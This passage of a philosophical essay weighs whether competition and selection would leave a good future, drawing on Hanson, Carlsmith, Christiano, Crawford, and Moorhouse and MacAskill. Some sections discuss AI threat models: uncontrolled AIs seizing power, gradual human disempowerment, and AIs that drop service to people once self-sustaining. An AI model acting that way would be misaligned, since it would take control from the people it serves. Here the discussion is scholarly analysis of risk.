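If these chances were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 (invented numbers), the lower bound would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to steer anything.

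The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If the chance were only 50% in that case, the bound would fall from 0.21 to 0.105. The calculation also leaves out extinction and a seizure of power by uncontrolled AIs. A 10% chance that one of these came first would lower the original bound from 0.21 to 0.189.

Assadi correctly concludes that people can dismiss the possibility only if they are very confident that at least one condition will hold. However, several moderate opinions can add up to great confidence. Someone who gave each of the three conditions an 80% chance, even if the earlier ones had failed, would put the possibility at no more than 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or under 1%. But the failures are probably connected. If there is no world government because states can't agree on anything, they are unlikely to coordinate in other ways. If there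 is none because conquest is too difficult, a defensive advantage is more likely.

### Descendants who want descendants

Competition can change how people live before it changes what they value. Garfinkel doubts that people took up farming because they had become less egalitarian or more in favor of slavery. He thinks changes in values largely followed changes in technology and the economy. But selection can also act on values directly, and Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* where that would eventually lead.

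Natural selection favours creatures that leave more descendants than their rivals in the long run, whether or not they want descendants. Humans have a mess of poorly understood habits and desires that led their ancestors to have children in the conditions of the time. The desire for sex, for example, reliably produced children until people had good contraception, and now it often produces none. A woman who simply wanted as many descendants as possible could work out how to get them in any new situation. Hanson expects that minds like hers would do better in varied and changing conditions. After enough further evolution, our descendants would know that they value having more descendants.

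He thinks this holds for artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under any system of government that leaves room for selection. If officials decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at winning over officials. He sees no escape except stopping evolution almost entirely, which would take a government strong enough to keep a whole civilisation from changing. He fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot, and would rather let evolution go on. In a later note he allows that having the most descendants might also serve other values under some stable arrangements, though these could be hard to maintain.

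A single abstract desire would probably not beat a mixture of ordinary ones. A mother who loves her children may raise them better than one who is calculating how many grandchildren they will produce, and people may be more willing to marry her. People who care about other things can also have large families to further those aims. For example, a people devoted to choral music could settle a thousand planets to fill them with choirs. Paul Christiano argues that selection would make them patient. If so, they could even put off the singing until they were safe.

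In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about what competition might remove from minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Humans spend much of their time on jokes, dancing, games and conversation, which may have survived partly because they are hard-to-fake signs of health and intelligence. If minds found ways to prove their abilities that took less effort, those that did nothing but work might earn more and make more copies. Minds that kept their leisure would then make up a shrinking share of the population, even if they all enjoyed it.

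Consciousness might disappear in a similar way. A digital mind could hand over its tasks to specialised programs, each faster at one job than a whole person, until nothing in the system was enough like a person to feel anything. This would happen only if consciousness gave no advantage. Assadi, discussing Bostrom's idea, compares the loss to whales losing their feet.

The selection Hanson describes seems more likely to produce the people of another morality than the contented people. A society can turn the wish for descendants into a duty, and so get children from people who would rather not have them. The council's early marriages would suit such a society well. In the fiercer competition Bostrom imagined, minds might lose both their moral sense and their humor, but they would have little in common with people who spend their evenings reading old histories.

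### Whether good values can compete

In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith approached the general problem by first distinguishing labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work but serves what the parents care about. Carlsmith thinks human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough, but human values might still compete if capable AIs served them.

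Carlsmith then distinguished two problems that people often confuse. The first resembles an arms race, in which both sides spend money on weapons that they would rather spend on something else. Colonists racing through space might likewise burn most of the resources they find to arrive first. Everybody loses, so everybody has a reason to agree to slow down, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they will often manage it.

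The harder problem arises when what someone values gives her rivals an advantage, though often it doesn't. For example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maker can gather resources in exactly the same way, and needs to act differently only when using them. Christiano calls the claim that good values can always keep up in this way the strategy-stealing assumption.

To show how a treaty against waste could fail, Carlsmith imagines agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would get a ship to the next one 1% sooner. An agent that makes paperclips would think this a terrible waste and would happily sign a treaty against it. The locusts would gain nothing from the treaty, because they like burning galaxies.

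Less exotic rivals could also have an advantage if they were willing to lie and cheat, had no frail humans to protect, or spent no time asking whether their conduct was acceptable. A moral sense could therefore be a handicap, and competition might weaken it even where nobody wanted to lose it.

The obvious remedy is to stop locust-like agents from appearing or becoming powerful. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to Cronus, who ate his children so they couldn't overthrow him. Anyone powerful enough to prevent dangerous values could also prevent experiment, growth and disagreement. He still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition.

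Carlsmith isn't sure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can understand itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be conscious too. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but that gives less hope to the weak, who have little to offer in return. A reader of the talk guessed that leaving locusts unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but thought that serious precautions would be needed unless space warfare favours the defender. Carlsmith was surprised by how many people confidently tell him that it does.

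### When nobody needs people

The need for human labour may have protected people from some of the effects of competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so its rulers have a reason to keep the population alive and reasonably healthy. A custom that killed everyone who adopted it would soon disappear. As AI replaces human work and thought, this protection weakens, and so do deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice, even if no AI seizes power.

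*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a partly critical reply, accepts the point about culture. Customs have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but they won't have to once machines do all the work. But it doubts that people would lose power this way unless the AIs were misaligned, meaning they had aims their users didn't intend. Garfinkel and Carlsmith give reasons to think that obedient AIs wouldn't be enough. For example, two generals with perfectly obedient machines can still have an arms race.

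*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps improving while people lose their influence. If the institutions that pay for chips and power stations were breaking down, AI progress might stop too. People might then have a chance to recover, though they would have to do it with broken institutions.

People also disagree about what selection does to the AIs themselves. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that we should not expect AIs to want to dominate us, because that desire is typical of creatures that evolved by competing for resources. People select AI systems for being useful, which pushes the systems towards pleasing their users, even slavishly. This is a good reply to the assumption that intelligent machines must be ambitious, but it depends on people continuing to do the selecting.

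*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how selection might affect whether AIs serve people. Once AIs can sustain their own growth without human help, serving people brings them less advantage, and selection can eventually eliminate this behaviour. Even before then, people have to maintain it by directing their support towards the AIs that benefit them. That takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, selection favours people who leave the effort to others.

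Gradual disempowerment is the most likely route to something like the contented people. If Darwin was right that conscience grows out of regret, people would have much less to regret if a machine replaced every stolen boat before morning. They might have little use for ideas of right and wrong if machines also fed them, entertained them and kept them from fighting, but losing the capacity for such ideas altogether would probably take many generations or deliberate changes to their brains. They would also be less secure than the people on the coast, because their peace would last only as long as the machines maintained it.

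### Norms that wander

Hanson has come to worry that selection on human cultures is now too weak. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he argues that humans owe their success to copying one another's behaviour. Groups with useful customs have grown and spread, while groups with harmful ones have shrunk. A single person or shop can test some customs, such as a new way of keeping accounts. But a whole society has to share its norms about marriage or schooling, so selection can improve those norms only if there are many societies and some do better than others.

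A culture also has to adapt as its circumstances change. Hanson compares this to driving along a winding road, which is easy at low speed with good steering. He thinks that in the last three centuries everything that helped cultures adapt has got worse.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures at most, and a single worldwide elite culture |
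| Selection | War, famine or disease soon punished harmful norms | Wealth and peace let harmful norms last for generations |
| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | Under 20 years |
| Attitude to new norms | Most people tried to live as their parents had | Activists, often young, try to change them |

Shared norms can then drift, much as they did in the society of a hundred norms, until they no longer help the people who hold them survive. Hanson regards falling birth rates as the main sign of this.

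Hanson's cultural drift differs from moral drift, which is change in values that isn't guided by reasons. The activists he describes may have excellent reasons. If reformers persuaded a country to free its slaves and it grew poorer and weaker as a result, the change would be harmful drift in Hanson's sense, even though almost everyone would consider it moral progress.

Hanson expects our civilisation to decline as Rome's did, with population falling first, then innovation, then tolerance. A religious group with large families, such as the Amish or the strictly Orthodox Jewish Haredim, might eventually replace it. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 410 million in two centuries and eight billion in just under three. But steady doubling for that long is a strong assumption. One commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's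 Cultural Drift argument* suggests that a growing group would change, and that its more liberal members might split off and become the majority.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by Hanson's interviewer, accepts much of his diagnosis but treats the predicted fall in innovation as the weakest step. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people make fewer discoveries, but Charles Jones, who helped develop those models, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and scientific institutions have made discovery less dependent on population size. Hanson concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but he doubts it will arrive within 50 to 100 years. His interviewer reasonably considers that timeline too pessimistic, given how fast AI is improving.

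Garfinkel gives drift a smaller role in history. He guesses that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. A reader replied that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, which makes a large difference to animals. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can be important and lasting, and said drift might matter more in future if selection becomes much weaker.

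It is also unclear for whom drift is a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if a badly adapted culture dies and a better adapted one replaces it, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that we value things in our culture that would disappear with it, and that Romans who loved their culture should have tried to prevent its fall. He is therefore judging drift by something like the fixed standard. Even if his theory of evolution shows that open inquiry is in danger, it can't show that it is worth saving.

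Hanson accepts a future of endless selection and is alarmed by its weakening. Both views fit the first priority he gave his interviewer, which is for something descended from us to continue. After that, he would pick the few things we value most and combine them with customs that help a people survive. For instance, open inquiry might last among people who also had large families.

Drifting norms would tend to produce people with a different morality, since a society can change every rule it has and still have rules. They are less likely to produce the forgetful people, who have lost our records but kept nearly all our values. The Christians who took over the Roman Empire threw out much of its culture because they disapproved of it, and descendants who rejected our values would have a similar reason to throw out our books.

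Later people who had forgotten us would still share our values only if something other than our records sustained those values. Some might last because they are useful. Hanson describes the Amish and Haredim as good, reliable people who keep their promises and help their neighbours, and a people without those habits would probably not last long. But slave-owning societies have lasted for centuries, so the need to survive is unlikely, by itself, to lead anyone to see that slavery is wrong.

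## The case that an unsteered future would still be good

Hanson expects selection to leave us with descendants who want, above all, to have descendants of their own. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also reasoned from selection but was more optimistic. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he argued that selection favours patient people, and that patient people mostly want good things for the world. His median expectation was a future much more altruistic than the present.

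Christiano describes two ways in which people's separate choices might add up to a good future even if nobody plans it. People might pursue their own interests and bargain with one another until the world was good to live in. Or some of them might care about the world in general and use their resources to improve it. The first route depends more on effective governments, efficient markets and people knowing what makes them happy, while the second depends more on what later people value and how much influence the altruists have.

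### If everyone looks after themselves

People who pursue their own interests could bring about a good future without aiming at one, if what is good for each person is close enough to what is good overall. The growth of wealth is an encouraging precedent. Hardly anyone in the past worked to make the whole world rich, but the world is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago, because both sides of a trade can gain from it. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this precedent in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the *Better Futures* series.

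Christiano doubts that the two go together closely enough. Self-interested people may make a pleasant world for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many new people as they could support. He thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, so he considers an empty planet an enormous loss. *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* suggests that people spread throughout the galaxy might live a trillion times as many happy lives as exist today. By that count, a humanity that never left the solar system would miss nearly all the value it could have had.

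Many readers won't count unborn people in this way and can disregard this loss. Christiano's other worry, that self-interest doesn't ensure that each new generation is capable of happiness, is harder to set aside. He knows of no law of nature that makes productive people happy. Joyless minds that craved survival could bargain for it very skilfully, and would have no selfish reason to become something happier. Machines that felt nothing could run a flourishing economy that benefited nobody.

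The contented people act only out of self-interest and affection. Suppose there are eighty thousand of them and the coast north of their last town is empty for a thousand miles. A young couple might move there for the fishing, but no one's reason for going would be that it would be good for more people to have lives like theirs. Whether that is a loss depends on whether Christiano is right about numbers.

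They are exposed to the other danger whatever we think about numbers. Their happiness comes from a temperament that none of them chose or maintains. If a hereditary melancholy began to spread, making each generation only slightly sadder than the last, they would sit with their sad neighbours and bring them food. They might look for a cure if it could help someone they knew. But probably nobody would spend her life on a cure that could only help people born two centuries later, or think that anyone ought to. Their world has stayed good for ten thousand years, so such luck can last, but they have no way to notice a gradual decline and decide to reverse it.

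Moorhouse and MacAskill add that self-interest can also lead people to create bad lives, such as those of miserable digital servants. They describe one theory on which self-interest might be enough for a good future. If welfare is all that matters, and if having a good experience tends to convince us that it is good, people who seek the best for themselves may all end up with much the same wonderful experiences. But they aren't confident in this theory, and they think the best experiences may be open only to minds very unlike ours. We might then be unable to try those experiences and remain ourselves, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat.

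People might also produce good things as a by-product of wanting something else. Nearly anyone with ambitious goals will need knowledge, and knowledge may be good in itself. This would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people produce more of a good thing when they want it for its own sake. Someone who only wants to be well read will buy some books, but far fewer than someone who loves owning them.

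### The arithmetic of patience

Christiano therefore puts most of his hope in altruists, and has to explain why competition wouldn't eliminate them. His answer is in effect the strategy-stealing assumption, that altruists can gather resources just as their rivals do and spend them on good ends later. Selection would then not favour selfish values over theirs.

Christiano admits that history doesn't look like this, and gives two explanations. Animals, including humans, rarely plan far ahead, so the ones that spread are those that enjoy what leads to spreading. And parents can't reliably pass on their values. Nor can a foundation reliably keep its values, because the new staff it must keep hiring gradually pull its aims back towards those of the general population. He expects both obstacles to weaken if people can build machines that plan well and keep their values.

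Once they weaken, he thinks, selection will favour people who care about the distant future. Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care what the world is like in a century may have more children, or work on institutions that will still exist then rather than on winning this year's vote. People who care mainly about their own near future lose influence because they spend their resources on it.

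Small differences in growth can have large effects over a long period. Suppose a patient group starts with 1% of all resources and increases them by 3% a year, while everyone else's grow by 2%. After *t* years the patient group's share is

s(t) = 0.01 × 1.03^t / (0.01 × 1.03^t + 0.99 × 1.02^t)

| Years | Patient group's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6% |
| 250 | 10% |
| 500 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

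The group reaches 57% only if, for five centuries, no government confiscates its savings, no war destroys them, and the economy keeps growing. Even the impatient majority would be about 20,000 times richer after 500 years at 2% a year, and it isn't clear that the resources within reach could support that.

The outcome depends most on the group's heirs. Suppose that every 25 years a tenth of the group's wealth passes to heirs who save no more than anyone else. After 500 years the group's share would be only about 12%, and it would never rise above about 54%. If about a fifth of the wealth passed to such heirs each generation, the group would gain almost nothing from its patience. No human family has come close to keeping one set of values for twenty generations, so Christiano's argument depends heavily on minds that can.

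A reader of the essay objected that Christiano's argument seemed to assume that people would soon build machines with stable values, that those values would still be altruistic, and that such machines could compete with other designs. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't dealt with this. He thought it more than 50% likely, but not 90%, that people would handle it, because everyone wanted the same outcome and no obstacle yet looked insurmountable. The reader replied that many AI researchers seemed happy to build systems out of loosely connected rules of thumb, and that a machine with stable values might be too inefficient to compete. These objections don't affect the arithmetic, but they make it much less certain that it will ever apply.

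Hanson broadly agrees with Christiano about the direction of selection. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he observes that human organisations can manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at much longer ones, and he expects competition eventually to produce units that care about the distant future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the process may be too slow. If people make the most important decisions soon and the results last, patient people won't have had time to grow rich. In the example above, they would still hold less than 3% after a century.

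### How much a few altruists can do

Christiano suspects that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. By their own standards, they should do at least as much good per unit of resources as anyone else, since otherwise they could copy what the others were doing. He thinks they would do many times as much, though he calls his reasoning on this point mostly vague hand-waving.

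Let *k* be the number of times more value that altruists create from each unit of resources. With 1% of the resources, they supply this share of all the value:

0.01k / (0.01k + 0.99)

If altruists control a share *s* of the resources, the actual world is worth s + (1 − s)/k of what it would be worth if they controlled everything.

| k | Altruists' share of the value | Value of the whole world, compared with the ideal |
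|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.1% |

Christiano's claim that altruists supply most of the value requires *k* to be about 100 or more. It could easily be that high if other people left their resources idle. A man who collected moons and kept them bare would create almost no value with them, while an altruist might fill one with happy people. So high a *k* is much less plausible for resources that people already use to live well. An altruist put in charge of one of the contented people's bays might prevent some illness and save a few boats, but she could hardly make the bay a hundred times better without adding many more people.

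The last column is less encouraging. When *k* is larger, altruists provide a larger share of the good, but only because everyone else is wasting more of what they have. When *k* is 1,000, altruists provide nearly all the good in a world that achieves about a ninetieth of what it could. So altruists could do most of the good in a future that isn't very good. For the future to be very good, their share of the resources has to grow. If it reached 57%, the world would be worth at least 57% of the ideal, whatever *k* was.

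The calculation also assumes that the other 99% of resources do at least a little good. If each unit of them instead did just a hundredth as much harm as an altruist's unit does good, the harm would cancel 99% of the good the altruists did.

### Patient people who want something else

Patient people aren't necessarily good, so Christiano needs a reason to think that those who care about the distant future care about it in roughly the right way. He offers several observations, mostly of academics and intellectuals, who he admits may not be typical. When people think about the far future, they tend to reason in ways that others would praise, even when nobody will hold them to account. They usually want their more enlightened preferences to prevail over hasty ones. He can sympathise with most people's hopes for the future, even when they differ from his own. Those who care especially about their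 own nation or family usually have some sense of fairness, and tend to care more universally once their basic needs are met.

He also thinks that partiality does limited damage. If X is a random trait with no moral significance, wanting people with X to flourish isn't very different from wanting people to flourish. That is reasonable if X is being Portuguese. But the people of another morality want their descendants to flourish as people who accept the spouse the council gives them, which is exactly what we object to. They are also very patient. The council plans marriages with grandchildren in mind, and its members would give up a good deal to keep the law going for another thousand years. Selection for patience would favour them at least as much as it favoured us.

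Neil Crawford makes a more general version of this objection. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, reconstructs Christiano's argument as three premises and disputes each of them:

1. People who care most about the future will have more influence over it than people who don't.
2. Their values are only modestly worse than ours.
3. If people with such values have the most influence, the future will be good.

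Against the second premise, Crawford points out that religious fundamentalists, Nazis, Maoists and ethnic supremacists have all cared strongly about the future. To see what fanatics would do to the argument, he uses the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how groups within a population grow and shrink:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows if it spreads faster than average and shrinks if it spreads more slowly. If there are only two groups, patient people with good values and impatient people, and the patient group always spreads faster, it eventually includes nearly everybody. If the patient group spreads at a rate of 1.5 and the impatient group at a rate of 1, the patient group's share rises from 1% to 60% in ten steps.

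Crawford then adds fanatics who start at 0.2% of the population and have a rate of 1.8. At first both patient groups gain share from the impatient majority. The well-meaning group's share peaks at just over 20% after about eight steps, when the average rate has caught up with its own, and then falls. The fanatics make up about 71% of the population after ten steps and 94% after fifteen. A patient group's success against impatient people is therefore very weak evidence of how it will do against patient rivals.

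Crawford grants that fanatics are unlikely to keep up a higher growth rate forever, and he gives an example that supports Christiano. Ten fanatical groups each start with 9.5% of the population, and a well-meaning group starts with 5%. At each step, the fanatical groups take turns so that one of them doubles while the other nine shrink to 0.8 times their size. The well-meaning group grows by a factor of 1.5 every step. Some fanatical group is always growing faster, but the well-meaning group eventually outnumbers them all because each fanatical group shrinks in nine steps out of ten.

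History gives some support to this picture. Nazism spread very quickly but held power in Germany for only twelve years, partly because the Nazis started wars with most of the country's neighbours. But fanatics wouldn't need to stay in power for long if they could do something irreversible while they had it. Crawford thinks they would be less reluctant than others to use new technology in radical ways, and more willing to seize power and silence their opponents. Well-meaning people have the advantage of thinking more carefully and cooperating more easily. He doesn't claim to know which side these differences favour, and he thinks nobody should be confident about it.

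Crawford objects to the first premise on the grounds that conscientious people hesitate. They have good reasons to avoid drastic action, because they know how much is at stake, how little they can predict, and that their own values may be mistaken. Someone with short-term aims has fewer such reasons, and may change the distant future without considering it. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. Christiano could answer that such effects push the future in no consistent direction, while the efforts of patient people accumulate. That answer is reasonable for most decisions, but it doesn't apply to a careless decision that nobody can undo.

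The third premise may fail because people with good aims may carry them out badly. They might build AI systems that don't share their values, or build systems that do and later find that the values were wrong. Crawford also mentions a conflict with aliens. He adds that good people are more likely to ruin their plans by accident than fanatics are to create a good world by accident, because there are many more ways for the future to go badly than well.

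Crawford concludes that we have no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good. This goes a little further than his objections support. They show that Christiano was too confident when he called the growing influence of patient people one of the most solid features of an uncertain future. But someone can be very unsure about spreading rates and still think that decent people have somewhat better prospects than Nazis, because they make better neighbours and keep more allies.

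### Would people come to agree?

Christiano's altruists could be a minority, but a more ambitious hope is that nearly everyone will eventually work out what is good and try to bring it about. A surprising number of people who saw drafts of Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* believed this. Some thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future, because he would discover what was valuable and come to want it.

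Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement on this scale is unlikely. It would have to be widespread, people would have to agree on the right view, and the view would have to motivate them to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A woman who fights poverty because she happens to care about the poor has this motivation only if she would change course on learning that something else mattered more.

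People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not survive once everyone has plenty of them. One person might then try to make life as blissful as possible and another to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and their ideal worlds could look nothing alike. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow much larger as they do more.

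Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it hard to stop, and in 1890 the church's president received a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If outsiders put similar pressure on the council, its people might one day disapprove of assigned marriage just as sincerely, even if no one had discovered anything about marriage.

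Extremely capable AI advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and errors in reasoning. This would settle many disagreements that look moral but depend on facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. But people may not want advice based on what they would conclude after long reflection. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that after a million years of reflection he would give the money to strangers, and he will still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare explaining such conclusions to telling a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC why online privacy matters. The comparison is a bit unfair to reflection, because reflection can continue over many generations, and the priest's descendants have had four and a half thousand years to get used to the idea.

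Abundance might also help. The thousandth luxury adds little to anyone's life, so very rich people may turn to helping others, whose needs are harder to exhaust. But today's billionaires give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, they own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield. Some selfish desires also have no limit. A person could always want to own more galaxies, or to have more shrines to himself than a rival has.

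Their main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, those facts may be very strange, and people may avoid learning them or may learn them and not care. If morality instead depends on our own attitudes, nothing outside us would lead everyone to the same conclusions. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters could differ on every detail, including which pleasures are best and what kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

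The second half of the dilemma depends on their earlier claim that only a narrow range of futures is nearly ideal. If slightly different ideas of pleasure lead to worlds that differ only slightly in value, people don't need to agree on the details. The dilemma is most convincing to someone who already thinks small differences greatly reduce a future's value.

### Trade between people who disagree

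People with different moral views can make deals even if they never come to agree. In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes exchanges after which each side thinks the world is a better place or that its obligations are better satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops dropping litter, both are pleased with the result, though neither has changed the other's mind.

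On a larger scale, most people might want a comfortable world close to home, while a few utilitarians might want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy. The utilitarians would give up only one galaxy among billions, and the majority would have all they wanted.

Some groups can even share the same place. People who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom could build a society that was both blissful and wise. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical future in which deep ecologists, who want to preserve natural ecosystems, share control with people who care about animal welfare. Each side might do better by compromising than by fighting for complete control. For example, they could keep most forests and spare the animals in them the worst diseases.

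Moorhouse and MacAskill consider deals like these the most likely way to reach a nearly ideal future. AI might make them easier by finding bargains that people had missed and writing unbreakable contracts. But trade works badly between groups that each want as much as possible of everything. Two religions that each want to fill the universe with temples to their own god have little to offer each other, even though they are more like each other than like an environmentalist.

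How well the best values do among such groups depends largely on what they start with. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences, such people will make up about ten in *N* of those whose wants have no limit. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would then make up about 1% of that group, the same share that Christiano imagined. If trade added nothing and the others' projects were nearly worthless, the future would be only about 1% as good as it could be.

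Threats could make matters worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture many of them unless he pays her. If he pays, she takes resources he would have spent well, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Even a small number of such threats could destroy much of the future's value if suffering counts for more than happiness. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats.

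A trade can easily turn into a threat, as it could in the council's society. Suppose its neighbours hate to see families shun daughters who refuse their assignments, and offer grain for each daughter the council lets go. The council needs grain and has no use for the daughters, so everyone gains, including the daughters. But after a few bad harvests, a councillor may realise that stricter assignments would produce more refusals, and so more grain. The neighbours could avoid this by paying the council to change the law instead, but it might refuse any offer because its people regard free choice as theft.

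The contented people could trade fish for timber, but they couldn't make a moral trade, because they have no moral views to satisfy. The forgetful people would be excellent partners for us if we could bargain with them. We would hardly need to, because even without having heard of us, they would spend their resources much as we would wish.

Trade also requires that more than a few people have power. If a handful of people own everything, the best values may not be represented among them. A majority might also ban something that it hardly cares about but a minority values above everything else. In a short summary of the essay, MacAskill compares this to most rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist could argue are the best goods money can buy.

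Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these difficulties don't give someone good reason to gather as much power as she can, even if she thinks nobody else will use it well. If people's values really do have so little in common, one person can achieve very little. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only one ten-millionth. If many kinds of minds could agree under good conditions, she would do far more by helping to bring those conditions about.

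MacAskill once thought that if we survive, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%, and the possibility of trade is one of the main reasons. In his summary he sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering, and he calls this a big caveat.

Christiano's estimate is surprisingly similar to MacAskill's, since each expects to get roughly a tenth of what he hopes for. Christiano expects that if people bargain successfully, the mixture of humanity's long-term interests will be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of ten, and probably not by a factor of a thousand. He measures the future against his own values, while MacAskill measures it against the best that could happen.

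They draw different lessons from it. Christiano calls a tenfold loss modest, and in 2013 he was more concerned with preventing disruptions to the future than with changing what people value. MacAskill sees the missing nine-tenths as a larger problem than the risk of extinction. Tomasik (2013), in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, also favoured work on values, because few people were doing it and because values seemed easier to shift than the chance of extinction. He also had mixed feelings about preventing extinction, since humanity might spread an astronomical amount of suffering through space.
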